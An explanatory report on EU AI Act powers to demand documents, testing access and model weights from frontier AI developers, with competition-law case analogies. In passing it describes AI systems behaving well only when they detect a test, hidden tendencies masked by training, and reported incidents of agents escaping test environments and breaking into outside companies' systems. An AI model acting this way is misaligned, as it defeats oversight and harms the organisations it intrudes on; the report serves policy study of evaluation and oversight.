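# How much model access regulators can legally demand for frontier AI risk assessment

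## What can a regulator ask to see, and what does the law mean by "necessary"?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time, such as those Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI train. Governments worry that these models could help someone build a weapon or attack computer systems, or that their operators could lose control of them. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes the AI Office, part of the European Commission, responsible for assessing those risks. The Act's heaviest duties apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", its category for the most capable models.

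The developer, the company that trains and controls a model (the "provider" in the Act), holds nearly all the evidence. Officials can read what the developer publishes and use the model as any customer would. For anything more, they need the developer's consent or a legal power. No court appears to have ruled on a demand for access to a frontier model, so the limits of such a power have to be inferred from cases about cartels, banks and personal data.

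### The levels of access

Researchers describe access to AI models with terms from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box access, where a tester sends inputs and sees outputs, from white-box access, where the tester also sees the model's internal computations and its weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Many levels of access fall between these two. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to documents, code and data about how the developer built the model. The levels below are ordered roughly from least to most access, though records about a model are a different kind of evidence from the model itself.

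A regulator can first ask for documents. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes a range from yes-or-no assurances to full internal test reports. OpenAI once gave METR, an independent evaluator, a yes-or-no assurance that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. A full report can show, for example, that the developer tested a model only with safeguards switched on, which makes the model look safer than it would be if someone bypassed them.

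Black-box queries let officials test the model themselves. If it declines to answer a question about a pathogen, it may lack the knowledge, or its safety training may be blocking the answer. Officials can find out which if the developer supplies a version without that training. Black-box testing can prove with a single bad output that a failure exists, but it can't rule out failures, no matter how many good outputs officials see.

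Output probabilities are the next step down. A language model writes by giving every possible next word-fragment a probability and then picking one. Suppose it would begin a harmful answer once in 2,000 attempts. A tester who sees only the chosen words needs thousands of queries to estimate that rate, while a tester who sees the probabilities can get a close estimate from a single query.

Reading internal activations means recording the intermediate numbers that a model computes while producing an answer. Testers can train a small program, called a probe, to recognise patterns in them. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, reports in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) that Anthropic did this with its model Mythos Preview. Anthropic found signs that the model was treating a situation as a test in 6.5% of cases, while the model wrote this in its visible reasoning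 in only 0.8%. A black-box examination would miss a model that behaves well only when it detects a test.

A tester who can also change the internal state can check whether such a pattern affects behaviour. When Anthropic damped a model's internal signals linked to recognising tests, some forms of bad behaviour became more common. Fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on chosen examples, can bring back abilities that safety training had hidden but not removed.

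Training logs record the settings, measurements and incidents of a training run, and developers usually also save intermediate versions of the model. Apollo's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) gives the example of a developer who sees alarming passages in a model's written reasoning and trains it on nicer-looking reasoning. After enough rounds the passages disappear, but nobody can tell from the finished model whether the underlying tendency has disappeared too. The log would at least show that the developer had trained the model to produce nicer-looking reasoning. Apollo is very uncertain how often training records will reveal problems that are hidden in the final version.

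Source code is useful to evaluators partly because fine-tuning a large model requires settings that the developer may have spent months getting right. With the developer's code, an evaluator doesn't have to work them out again. While EU lawmakers were drafting the AI Act in 2021, Google argued to them that there would always be better methods than direct access to source code, but the final text does mention source code.

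With access to the hosting infrastructure (the computers and control systems around the model), a regulator could check whether safeguards work together. For example, a monitor may catch all misuse in the sessions it covers but miss a whole class of internal sessions not connected to it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), from the policy research institute GovAI, proposes this access for outside evaluators because some weaknesses arise only at the boundaries between systems.

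The deepest level is a full copy of the weights, which officials could run on their own machines.

EU law now includes much of the access that researchers want. The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, lists forms of access that the Commission may request for an evaluation, including source code, weights, hosting infrastructure and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state.

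### Using the weights and holding a copy

Unlike the others, the last level lets an evaluator work with a model's weights while they stay on the developer's servers, and this matters for every legal argument about it. The evaluator submits an experiment, the developer's system runs it, and only the results come back. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access. In their comparison of techniques, it allows everything that unrestricted white-box access does, from hand-written attacks to fine-tuning, except copying the weights.

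Once a copy of a model leaves the developer's control, it is very hard to recall. In February 2023, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses this leak as its example of accidental exposure.

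With hosted access, a tester may be able to reconstruct the weights from some internal readings, so the developer's system has to limit what it outputs. Casper and colleagues describe the design of such systems as an open research problem. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes combining protected hardware with an interface that passes on analytical signals but never the raw weights. A low-technology alternative is a secure room at the developer's offices.

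The official also loses some independence, because a developer that hosts the test may be able to watch it. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that a test may be worthless the next time if its questions reach the developer. The 2026 regulation partly addresses this by letting the Commission order a developer to switch off logging of the Commission's access, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. Keeping a copy of the model on government machines would avoid the problem altogether, but would create a second place from which someone could steal it.

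### What each side stands to lose

Regulators mainly fear approving something they could not properly examine, and voluntary arrangements give them some reason to. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The only outside investigation was by three researchers, who worked for six days at OpenAI's offices. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that they had seven pre-agreed questions, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information from their report. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, although the EU's Code of Practice for these models treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Government testers do not seem much better off. IAPS's policy brief *Evaluation Awareness*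 counts the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation among the evaluators that lack the time and access for rigorous testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) states that outsiders have no reliable way to judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate.

Developers' fears about giving access are reasonable too. Cen and Alur observe in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch. Apollo notes that training data is valuable mainly in bulk, so a developer can protect it by limiting how much leaves its machines, but a trick of model design may fit into two sentences, and no technical control can make an evaluator forget it. An evaluator who works for several companies might carry such knowledge from one to the next, though Casper and colleagues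 reply that developers already run this risk whenever a rival hires their staff. Leaks can also hurt the public, since a thief can remove a stolen model's safeguards. The worry about trade secrets extends to what evaluators publish, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both sought significant control over such publications, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026).

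Secure access also costs money, because it takes engineers to build and staff to supervise. A long evaluation just before launch can delay a release. A regulator would struggle to hire the expertise. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the developers' own industry body, notes that few organisations can do such work rigorously and securely.

Some of these sources have a stake in the question. Apollo carries out evaluations and plans to offer training-run assessments, and Google supported the study by Hurel and colleagues. That study also excludes government regulators, so it does not directly measure how likely a regulator is to leak.

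### Four kinds of legal measure

A legal power to obtain evidence usually takes one of four forms, and each shifts the work and the risk differently.

A request for information is a demand that a company send documents or answers. It binds the company when the authority makes it by formal decision. The company does the searching, which takes officials little effort but makes them depend on what the company finds and how honestly it answers. Article 91 of the AI Act gives the Commission this type of power.

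In an inspection, officials go to the company's premises and examine and copy records themselves. An unannounced inspection, which lawyers call a dawn raid, suits cases where a company might hide or destroy evidence. Competition authorities have long relied on dawn raids against cartels.

An order to open a system for testing is less familiar than the first two measures. Those mostly collect existing evidence, whereas this one lets officials produce new evidence by running experiments. The main example for frontier models is Article 92 of the AI Act. It allows the Commission to request access through application programming interfaces, the channels by which one program uses another, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". In this report, "access decision" means a Commission decision requesting such access.

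Under continuing supervision, a regulator follows a firm year after year and asks for information without first suspecting it of anything. Bank supervision is the standard example. GovAI describes a similar but voluntary arrangement for AI, called "embedded assessments". Independent evaluators would have employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, and would publish reports at least quarterly. Heads of frontier AI companies have committed to hosting these assessments, but their commitments give a regulator no power if a company backs out.

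### Legal basis, reasons, necessity and proportionality

Four legal ideas determine whether a regulator's demand would survive a legal challenge in Europe, and a restaurant example can explain them. Several customers fall ill after eating the fish soup, and a food inspector starts asking questions.

The inspector first needs a legal basis, which is a provision of law that grants the power to make the request. A food safety statute may let the inspector see the refrigerator records, but it will not let them demand the owner's divorce papers.

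The statement of reasons is the part of a decision that explains why the authority took it. If the inspector writes, "Customers fell ill on Tuesday, and we want Tuesday's temperature records," the owner can see what the inspector is after, and a court can check the demand against its purpose. The EU treaties require EU institutions to give reasons for their binding decisions. Under the AI Act, a request for information must also state its legal basis and purpose, and a request for access to a model must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons.

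A demand is necessary if it serves the stated purpose and goes no further than that purpose requires. A demand for that week's records easily meets this test, but a demand for ten years of records probably does not, unless the inspector can explain what the older ones would add.

Proportionality is the wider test, and it has three steps. Suppose the inspector wants the owner's secret soup recipe. The demand must be suitable, meaning that the recipe could help find the cause. It must also be necessary, which at this step means that no less intrusive measure would work as well. If testing a sample of the soup would reveal as much, the demand fails. Finally, the demand must not be excessive for its aim. Even if only the recipe would reveal the cause, one mild stomach ache might not justify taking it.

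"Necessary" is therefore both a limit written into particular powers and the middle step of the general proportionality test. Article 91 of the AI Act covers information "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance", but when a request comes from the scientific panel, the independent experts who support the AI Office, the information must be "necessary and proportionate". The 2026 regulation requires access to a model to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". Whatever the wording of the provision, the Commission must act proportionately, because proportionality is a general principle of EU law.

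They leave room for argument about how strict the test is, though. A court might ask only whether officials could reasonably think the material would help them, or it might make them show that nothing less intrusive would work. A demand to test a model on the developer's servers could pass either version, but a demand for a copy of the weights might pass only the first, because hosted access allows nearly the same experiments. US courts start by asking whether the material is reasonably relevant to a lawful inquiry, which is a looser test than either the second version or the full European test.

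## What does the EU AI Act let the Commission demand?

The Commission can demand that the developer of a general-purpose AI model provide documents, answers and access to the model itself for testing, and it can fine a developer that refuses. These powers come from Articles 91 to 94 and 101 of the AI Act and took effect on 2 August 2026. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus changed other parts of the Act in July 2026 but did not change the wording of Articles 91 and 92. None of the five articles lets officials enter and search a developer's offices, as in a dawn raid, so the Commission has to rely on the threat of a fine.

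### Requests for information

Article 91, in the amended text that the European Commission publishes, lets the Commission request the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 already require developers to draw up, such as the technical description of the model. The Commission can also request "any additional information" that is necessary to assess whether the developer complies with the Act. Only the additional information has to be necessary, so a developer would struggle to argue that the Commission doesn't need the required documentation, but it could make that argument about its raw training logs.

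The Commission can use this power to check compliance, but general curiosity about a risk isn't enough. It may also request information on behalf of the scientific panel if the panel gives good reasons for needing it for its own tasks. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

Each request must specify the information required, set a deadline, and state the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A developer's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the developer stays responsible for what they send.

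The Act allows, but doesn't require, the AI Office to hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before sending a request. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the AI Office's preferred first step, with formal powers reserved for cases where talking is not enough. Starting with dialogue should help the Commission in court, because it can show that it tried a milder measure before compelling anyone.

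### Evaluations and their two triggers

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model in two situations. In both, it must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

In the first situation, the AI Office wants to check compliance and the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. Evaluation is therefore a second step, and a developer would have an obvious objection if the Commission demanded access to a model without first requesting documents, or without explaining why they were insufficient.

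In the second situation, the AI Office wants to investigate systemic risks at EU level. These risks come from the most capable models and could affect, for example, public health or security across the Union. Here the Act doesn't require the AI Office to request information first. The Act lists a "qualified alert", a formal warning from the scientific panel, only as the typical occasion ("in particular"), so the AI Office could probably act without one. This trigger covers only models with systemic risk, whereas the compliance trigger covers all general-purpose models.

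Suppose a developer reports that its new model can't help anyone make a pathogen, but the test results it provides seem too limited to show this. To use the compliance trigger, the Commission would first ask for the full results and then explain why they are insufficient. If the scientific panel had warned that several models were becoming dangerous in this way, the Commission could test the model without taking those steps.

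The request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, set a deadline, and mention the fines for failing to provide access. Article 92, in the European Commission's amended text, again allows a structured dialogue before the request, this time about the developer's internal testing, safeguards and other measures against systemic risk.

The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing, and it will probably need them. Only about 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before the powers took effect (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The Commission plans an EU evaluation capacity but does not expect it to start work until 2027 (European Commission, 2026). When appointing an expert, the Commission must consider the expert's ties to developers, including contracts from at least the previous 12 months,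 and ability to keep information secure. The developer may object to an expert who does not meet the criteria but cannot veto the appointment.

Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains that an evaluation can lead the Commission to use Article 93 to require a developer to reduce a risk or, at the extreme, to withdraw the model from the market. The developer can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

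### Procedural rights and fines

Article 94 gives developers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on product safety checks, adapted as needed (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 94*). Under Article 18, an authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the company how to challenge it. The authority must also give the company at least ten working days to present its case before acting, unless the matter is too urgent.

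A decision requiring access to a model is a formal decision, so a developer has a good argument that this borrowed right obliges the Commission to hear it before adopting one. The argument is weaker for an ordinary request for information, which may not count as a "measure, decision or order".

Fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Sources differ on whether this cap also applies to a developer that only refuses to cooperate. Christoph gives a lower cap of 1% or €7.5 million for refusing information or access. The amended provision in the European Commission's *Article 101* has no lower cap and lists these refusals alongside breaches of the Act's main duties. The lower figures resemble those in Article 99 for false answers to national authorities and testing bodies.

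To fine a developer, the Commission must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and the fine must be proportionate. The Commission must also send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Article 101 also mentions "periodic penalty payments", charges that accumulate until a company complies, but only in explaining how to set the amount. The powers it lists include only fines. If the Commission can't charge by the day, a rich developer might decide that one fine costs less than giving access to its model. The Commission could fine the developer again if it kept refusing, but would have to repeat the procedure.

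### Does "strictly necessary" apply?

The Act's strictest wording on necessity is in Article 78, on confidentiality. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78*, authorities "shall request only data that is strictly necessary" for assessing the risk posed by AI systems and for exercising their powers. They must also protect the data with adequate cybersecurity measures and delete it as soon as they no longer need it.

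This limit appears to cover the Commission's work on general-purpose models. The Commission could argue otherwise, because the paragraph refers to "AI systems" and the Act distinguishes a system, such as a chatbot, from the model inside it. But the paragraph applies to the authorities covered by the one before it, which names the Commission first. The Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 also applies the paragraph to the independent experts who evaluate models, and it would be odd for the limit to bind them but not the institution they work for.

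The Act doesn't define "strictly", so it is uncertain how much the word adds. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that it sets a disproportionately high threshold for regulators. On a demanding reading, the Commission would have to show that it couldn't do the evaluation without the particular data. This would go well beyond the 2026 regulation's test, which requires access to be "appropriate" to the evaluation's objectives.

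The limit applies to requests for data, however, which could push the Commission towards testing on the developer's servers. An official who runs an experiment there and takes away the results obtains far less data than one who takes a copy of the weights, which must then be guarded and deleted on time. Article 78 also doesn't give developers a general right to withhold information. It expressly protects source code and trade secrets once the authorities have them, which would make little sense if developers could always refuse to hand them over.

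### What an access decision can cover

The Commission adopted Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 on 20 July 2026 to set out how evaluations work. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Article 2 of the regulation contains the rules on access.

The first paragraph requires an access decision to specify the technical means, tools, components, conditions and time limit. The decision may also set minimum performance standards, including how fast the model responds and how many queries it can handle. Without such standards, a developer could technically comply by providing a connection too slow for officials to finish their tests.

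The second paragraph lists six forms of access. It defines none of them, so each leaves something to argue about.

| Form of access | What officials could do with it | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Application programming interfaces | Send large numbers of queries automatically | Whether the developer must supply output probabilities or a version without safety training |
| Internal access | Probably use the model through the developer's own staff tools | What "internal" covers |
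| Source code | Study and reuse the developer's programs | Whether it includes the code for training as well as the code that runs the model |
| Model weights | Examine the model directly and run their own experiments | Whether officials may take a copy or must work on the developer's servers |
| Hosting infrastructure | Check monitoring and security around the model | How far they may go into systems shared with other models |
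| Inspecting and modifying the system state | Probably read activations and change them | Whether it stretches to fine-tuning, since the text refers to changes "during interaction with the model" |

The list omits training logs and earlier versions of a model. The Commission could request the logs as additional information under Article 91, or rely on the next sentence of the regulation, under which access may include, but isn't limited to, "all levels of access granted to employees". A developer whose research staff can open the training logs might therefore have to let officials open them too.

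The same paragraph requires developers to remove technical and other constraints that would materially impede an appropriate evaluation. For example, if officials want to know what a model can do without a filter that blocks questions about nerve agents, the developer may have to turn the filter off.

The third paragraph lets the Commission have logging switched off. This keeps test questions secret, but the developer also uses logs to detect attempts to steal the model. A sensible compromise might be to keep security alarms running while hiding the content of the tests, although the regulation doesn't include one.

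The fourth paragraph requires the developer to provide access without undue delay, and it again refers to necessity. The Commission must be able to reach all the elements of the model "which are necessary" to achieve the purposes in Article 92. A developer can cite that phrase to resist a demand for something irrelevant, as can the Commission to insist on something the developer has left out.

### How the draft changed

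The Commission published a draft on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April. PPC Land (2026) quotes much of the draft, which already listed the forms of access, including access to weights and hosting infrastructure.

The draft would have let the Commission order developers to "disable and remove" logging measures. The final text keeps only "disable", which helps developers that worry about security. The Commission also raised the minimum time for answering preliminary findings from 14 days to 21.

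AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, objected early on to the rule about employee-level access. It called the rule "an inconsistent, provider-dependent standard", because a company that gives its staff wide access would have to give officials wide access too. The association wanted the regulation to allow access "necessary and proportionate to the evaluation objectives" instead. The Commission kept the rule and, if anything, widened it by adding that access "is not limited to" what employees have.

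AI & Partners also objected that developers could not contest the terms of access before they had to comply. In its view, this raised a problem under Article 47 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which guarantees an effective remedy. The final rules on access still contain no procedure for contesting the terms in advance. Article 94 may partly address this, because a hearing before the decision would let a developer object, though only to the Commission itself.

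In an open letter to EU leaders, the civil society groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain have since pressed for firmer use of the powers (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They want the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to build the capacity to verify what developers report, such as computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations.

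### Does the regulation go beyond the Act?

Article 92 allows access through programming interfaces "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It doesn't mention weights, hosting infrastructure or employees, so a developer could argue that the Commission has given itself powers that lawmakers never granted.

The objection has a basis in EU constitutional law. The Act authorises the Commission to set "detailed arrangements and the conditions" for evaluations. In *Parliament v Commission* (2014), the Court of Justice held that an implementing measure may add detail to a law but may not supplement or amend it. A court would therefore have to decide whether requiring each form of access only adds detail to what Article 92 already allows.

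The Commission has a good argument that it can demand access to weights. Article 92 gives it access to "the general-purpose AI model", and a model consists largely of its weights. The article also includes source code among the "technical means" of access, although source code isn't literally a means of reaching a model, which suggests that lawmakers understood the phrase broadly. Reading and changing the model's internal state also looks like a technical means of examining it. These arguments don't settle whether officials may take a copy away, because "access to model weights" could mean either a copy or supervised use on the developer's machines.

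A demand for access to hosting infrastructure is harder to defend, because the infrastructure isn't part of the model. The Commission could argue that the Act expects it to look at safeguards, and that some safeguards exist only in that infrastructure. The employee-level rule looks the most open to legal challenge, because a developer's staff may see future products, customers' data and unrelated research, and Article 92 gives the Commission no right to those.

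No court has yet considered the regulation, but a court would probably uphold the rule by reading it narrowly, as covering only employees' access to the model under evaluation and only where the evaluation needs it. Even if a court struck out part of the list, the Commission could still rely directly on Article 92 and argue that the access it wanted was an "appropriate technical means".

### What developers have promised outside evaluators

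Many developers have voluntarily promised some access. They can show that they comply with the Act by following the commitments in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, finished in July 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, as Christoph notes, while Meta declined.

The Code's chapter on safety and security requires signatories to have independent outside evaluators test a model with systemic risk before release, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the signatory has searched properly and found nobody qualified. After release, the signatory must give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to its most capable released version, including any written reasoning. Evaluators should also get the version with the fewest safety measures, unless the model is already known to be similarly safe.

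The Code also expects evaluation teams to get deeper technical access where appropriate, such as access to activations, raw outputs and gradients. Gradients show how small changes to a model's internal numbers would change its output.

Under these promises, the developer chooses the evaluators and makes the first judgement about what is "adequate" or "appropriate". The promises give the Commission itself no right of access. But they could weaken a developer's later objections, because a company that lets a contractor read its model's activations will find it hard to argue that no official could safely do the same. Under Article 101, the Commission must take commitments in the Code into account when it sets a fine.

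### The 2026 requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026, just before the Commission's powers took effect, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. On 31 July, senior Commission officials responded that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026).

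There is strong evidence that the Commission began sending requests in August, although Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, dates those to OpenAI and Anthropic to October. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, whose firm represents developers of general-purpose models, gives 24 August as the date of the first formal requests. Two days later, Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, quoted a Commission spokesman confirming that more than 30 companies had received requests.

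The Commission didn't name the companies at first. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, identified OpenAI and Anthropic and mentioned several Chinese companies in an interview that Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported on 12 October. That report may explain the October date. Virkkunen described the requests in very similar terms in August and October, so OpenAI and Anthropic probably received the August requests.

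Those requests covered more than the incidents. Virkkunen told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission wanted to know how developers stop people, or AI, from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of. Both companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but it judged them insufficient.

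Uuk reports that by 24 November the Commission had sent both companies a later set of questions directly about the incidents, asking how many had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The Commission may have sent these questions in October, since Stanciuc describes the October requests in similar terms.

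Mätzler reports that the August requests were titled "Simple request for information". Article 91 contains no such category and requires developers to supply what the Commission requests. But according to Euractiv, a developer that doesn't answer gets a second request before it risks a fine. The Commission may be copying competition law, which lets companies decline to answer a simple request.

As of 6 December 2026, the Commission was assessing the replies and had sent both companies only requests for information. It had not announced an access decision against either. Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, reports that formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January. Under the 2026 regulation, the Commission can use its investigative powers, including demanding access to a model, before it opens proceedings.

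### Does the research exemption cover unreleased models?

The Commission's power to evaluate models under Article 92 of the Act may not cover unreleased models at all. The August questions mostly avoided this problem, but the possible proceedings raise it because both incidents happened during testing, before the developers had released the models in the EU. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Article 92 only allows evaluations of general-purpose AI models, and the definition of these in Article 3(63) leaves out models "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before release.

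Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argued that the Act plainly doesn't apply to development and testing. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent as in service because it had escaped, in comments to Euronews reproduced in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). A Commission official said that the Commission won't enforce the Act in the testing phase, but argued that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU. Euronews reports that the Commission compares the case to a virus escaping from a laboratory, and that it is pushing a broader reading of the law, which would let the AI Office police the development phase in some circumstances.

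The comparison explains why someone should have the power to investigate, but it doesn't show that the Act grants that power. The exemption ends when a developer places a model on the market or puts it into service, and an accidental escape doesn't count as either. The exemption also doesn't cover "testing in real-world conditions", but that phrase seems to refer to planned trials, and the developers had meant to keep these tests contained.

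The Commission has a better argument based on duties that begin before release. Developers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. Article 55 requires them to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its sale and use. The Commission also says developers must evaluate advanced models before placing them on the EU market. These duties would be hard to explain if the exemption covered everything before release. Stanciuc reports a related theory from people familiar with the case, which is that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

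The exemption would probably be strongest against a demand to test a model that its developer has never released and doesn't plan to release. Once a developer releases a model, the Commission has a much stronger claim to the records of how it was tested, because it needs them to check the developer's risk assessment. The Commission can also ask a company about the security of models already on sale, and an escape during testing is a good reason to ask. OpenAI and Anthropic would find it difficult to refuse to answer those questions, but they would have a serious argument against a decision requiring access to an unreleased model, even one that had already broken into another company's systems.

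## How have EU courts judged competition authorities' requests for information?

EU courts have ruled many times on the Commission's power to request information under competition law, but no court has yet interpreted the very similar power in the AI Act. Article 18 of Regulation 1/2003, which governs the Commission's investigations of cartels and abuses of market power, lets the Commission require companies to provide "all necessary information". Article 91 of the AI Act follows it closely, including in what a binding request must contain. If a developer challenged a request from the AI Office, both sides would probably begin by citing the competition cases.

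### What counts as necessary information

Under Article 18, the Commission can ask a company for information by simple request or by formal decision. The company may decline to answer a simple request, though the Commission can fine it for a false or misleading answer. A formal decision obliges the company to answer. If it doesn't, the Commission can fine it up to 1% of its annual turnover and add daily penalties until it complies. The company can challenge the decision in the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts in Luxembourg, and then appeal on points of law to the Court of Justice. It normally has to answer while the challenge is pending.

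Judges assess whether information is necessary by comparing the request with the infringement the Commission says it suspects. In *Meta Platforms Ireland v Commission* (2023), the EU General Court took its test from an earlier case about the chipmaker Qualcomm. A request passes if officials "could reasonably suppose", when they made it, that the answer might help them determine whether the company committed the suspected infringement.

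Suppose the Commission suspects two cement makers of fixing prices and asks for a sales director's diary. The request is lawful even if the diary contains only personal appointments, because officials could reasonably have expected it to show meetings with the rival. A request for the company's research on stronger concrete would probably fail, because nobody could explain how that research might reveal a price agreement.

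This standard is easy to meet. The Commission doesn't have to show that the information will help, or that it couldn't build its case without the information. Even when it already has proof of an infringement, it may ask for more to establish how long the infringement lasted or who else took part. Under a separate proportionality rule, the work of answering must not be excessive for the needs of the investigation, but companies have had little success invoking this rule.

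The test depends on the Commission stating what it suspects, because nobody can judge a request against a vague purpose. HeidelbergCement, a German building materials company, won its case on this point.

### HeidelbergCement: detailed questions and a vague suspicion

The Commission inspected cement companies in November 2008 and September 2009, and then sent HeidelbergCement three requests for information. In November 2010 it showed the company a draft of a further questionnaire and received comments. The next month it opened formal proceedings against HeidelbergCement and seven other companies.

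The Commission sent the final questionnaire with a binding decision in March 2011. The 94-page questionnaire required detailed information about transactions in twelve member states over ten years. HeidelbergCement had twelve weeks to answer ten sets of questions and two weeks to answer an eleventh, about contacts and meetings. It asked for another 18 weeks, and the Commission refused.

The Commission explained its request in a few lines, saying that it was investigating restrictions on trade, market-sharing, price coordination and "other anti-competitive practices relating thereto" in the markets for cement and related products. HeidelbergCement argued that it could not identify any specific infringement from this description. The Commission replied that it was still at a preliminary stage and could not be expected to describe the infringement in detail.

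The General Court upheld the Commission's decision in 2014, although it criticised the decision's "very general terms". In *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union overturned that judgment and annulled the decision. It called the Commission's reasons "excessively brief" and "vague and generic", especially given the length of the questionnaire.

The products under investigation were unclear because the Commission had given only examples of them. The geographic scope was also unclear. The decision referred to the whole EU or European Economic Area, the earlier decision opening proceedings referred "in particular" to ten countries, and the questionnaire added Denmark and Greece. A manager reading a question about Danish sales could not have told whether the Commission suspected anything in Denmark.

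The timing of the request also mattered. The Court of Justice accepted that the Commission often knows little at the start of an investigation. It had already allowed some imprecision in decisions ordering inspections for that reason, although judges apply a stricter test to the evidence behind an inspection. But this request came more than two years after the first inspections, after several earlier requests, and months after the Commission had opened proceedings. By then, the Commission had enough information to describe its suspicions more precisely.

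So the Commission has to give better reasons as it learns more. The wording that HeidelbergCement successfully challenged might have been acceptable in a first request in 2009. If the same approach applies to the AI Act, the AI Office could ask a developer fairly general questions at first, but would have to be more specific in a binding decision that followed months of correspondence.

HeidelbergCement also argued that the information was unnecessary, that the deadline was too short and that the Commission had no right to make the company process data. The Court of Justice didn't examine those arguments because it had already found the Commission's reasons inadequate. The judgment therefore doesn't establish that 94 pages is too long.

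Another cement company partly succeeded in *Schwenk Zement v Commission* (2014). The General Court held that two weeks was too short to answer the eleventh set of questions and annulled that part of the decision addressed to Schwenk. The Commission remained free to ask the same questions with a longer deadline.

HeidelbergCement's victory also came too late to help it much, because the Commission had closed the cement investigation in July 2015, eight months before the judgment.

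### Qualcomm: a burdensome request late in the case

Qualcomm challenged the burden of a request more directly and lost. The Commission suspected it of selling certain chips for mobile internet devices below cost between 2009 and 2011 to drive a smaller competitor, Icera, out of the market. In December 2015 the Commission sent Qualcomm a statement of objections, which sets out its preliminary case against a company. Qualcomm replied in writing and then at a hearing.

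In early 2017 the Commission asked for more information about Qualcomm's prices and costs. When Qualcomm objected, the Commission turned the request into a binding decision. To comply, Qualcomm would have to collect and process large amounts of old data, much of which it didn't keep in the form the Commission wanted.

Qualcomm argued that the Commission should have finished gathering facts before sending the statement of objections. It also argued that the questions went beyond the case described in that statement, that the workload was disproportionate, and that the Commission was making Qualcomm do the investigators' job. These arguments failed, as did its claim that the questions infringed its right not to incriminate itself.

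The General Court dismissed the challenge in April 2019, and the Court of Justice dismissed the appeal in January 2021. Neither court accepted that the Commission must stop investigating once it has sent its objections. Qualcomm had disputed in its reply how the Commission compared Qualcomm's prices with its costs, and the Commission was entitled to check those arguments. Otherwise, a company could raise a new factual defence late in the case and then refuse to provide the data needed to test it.

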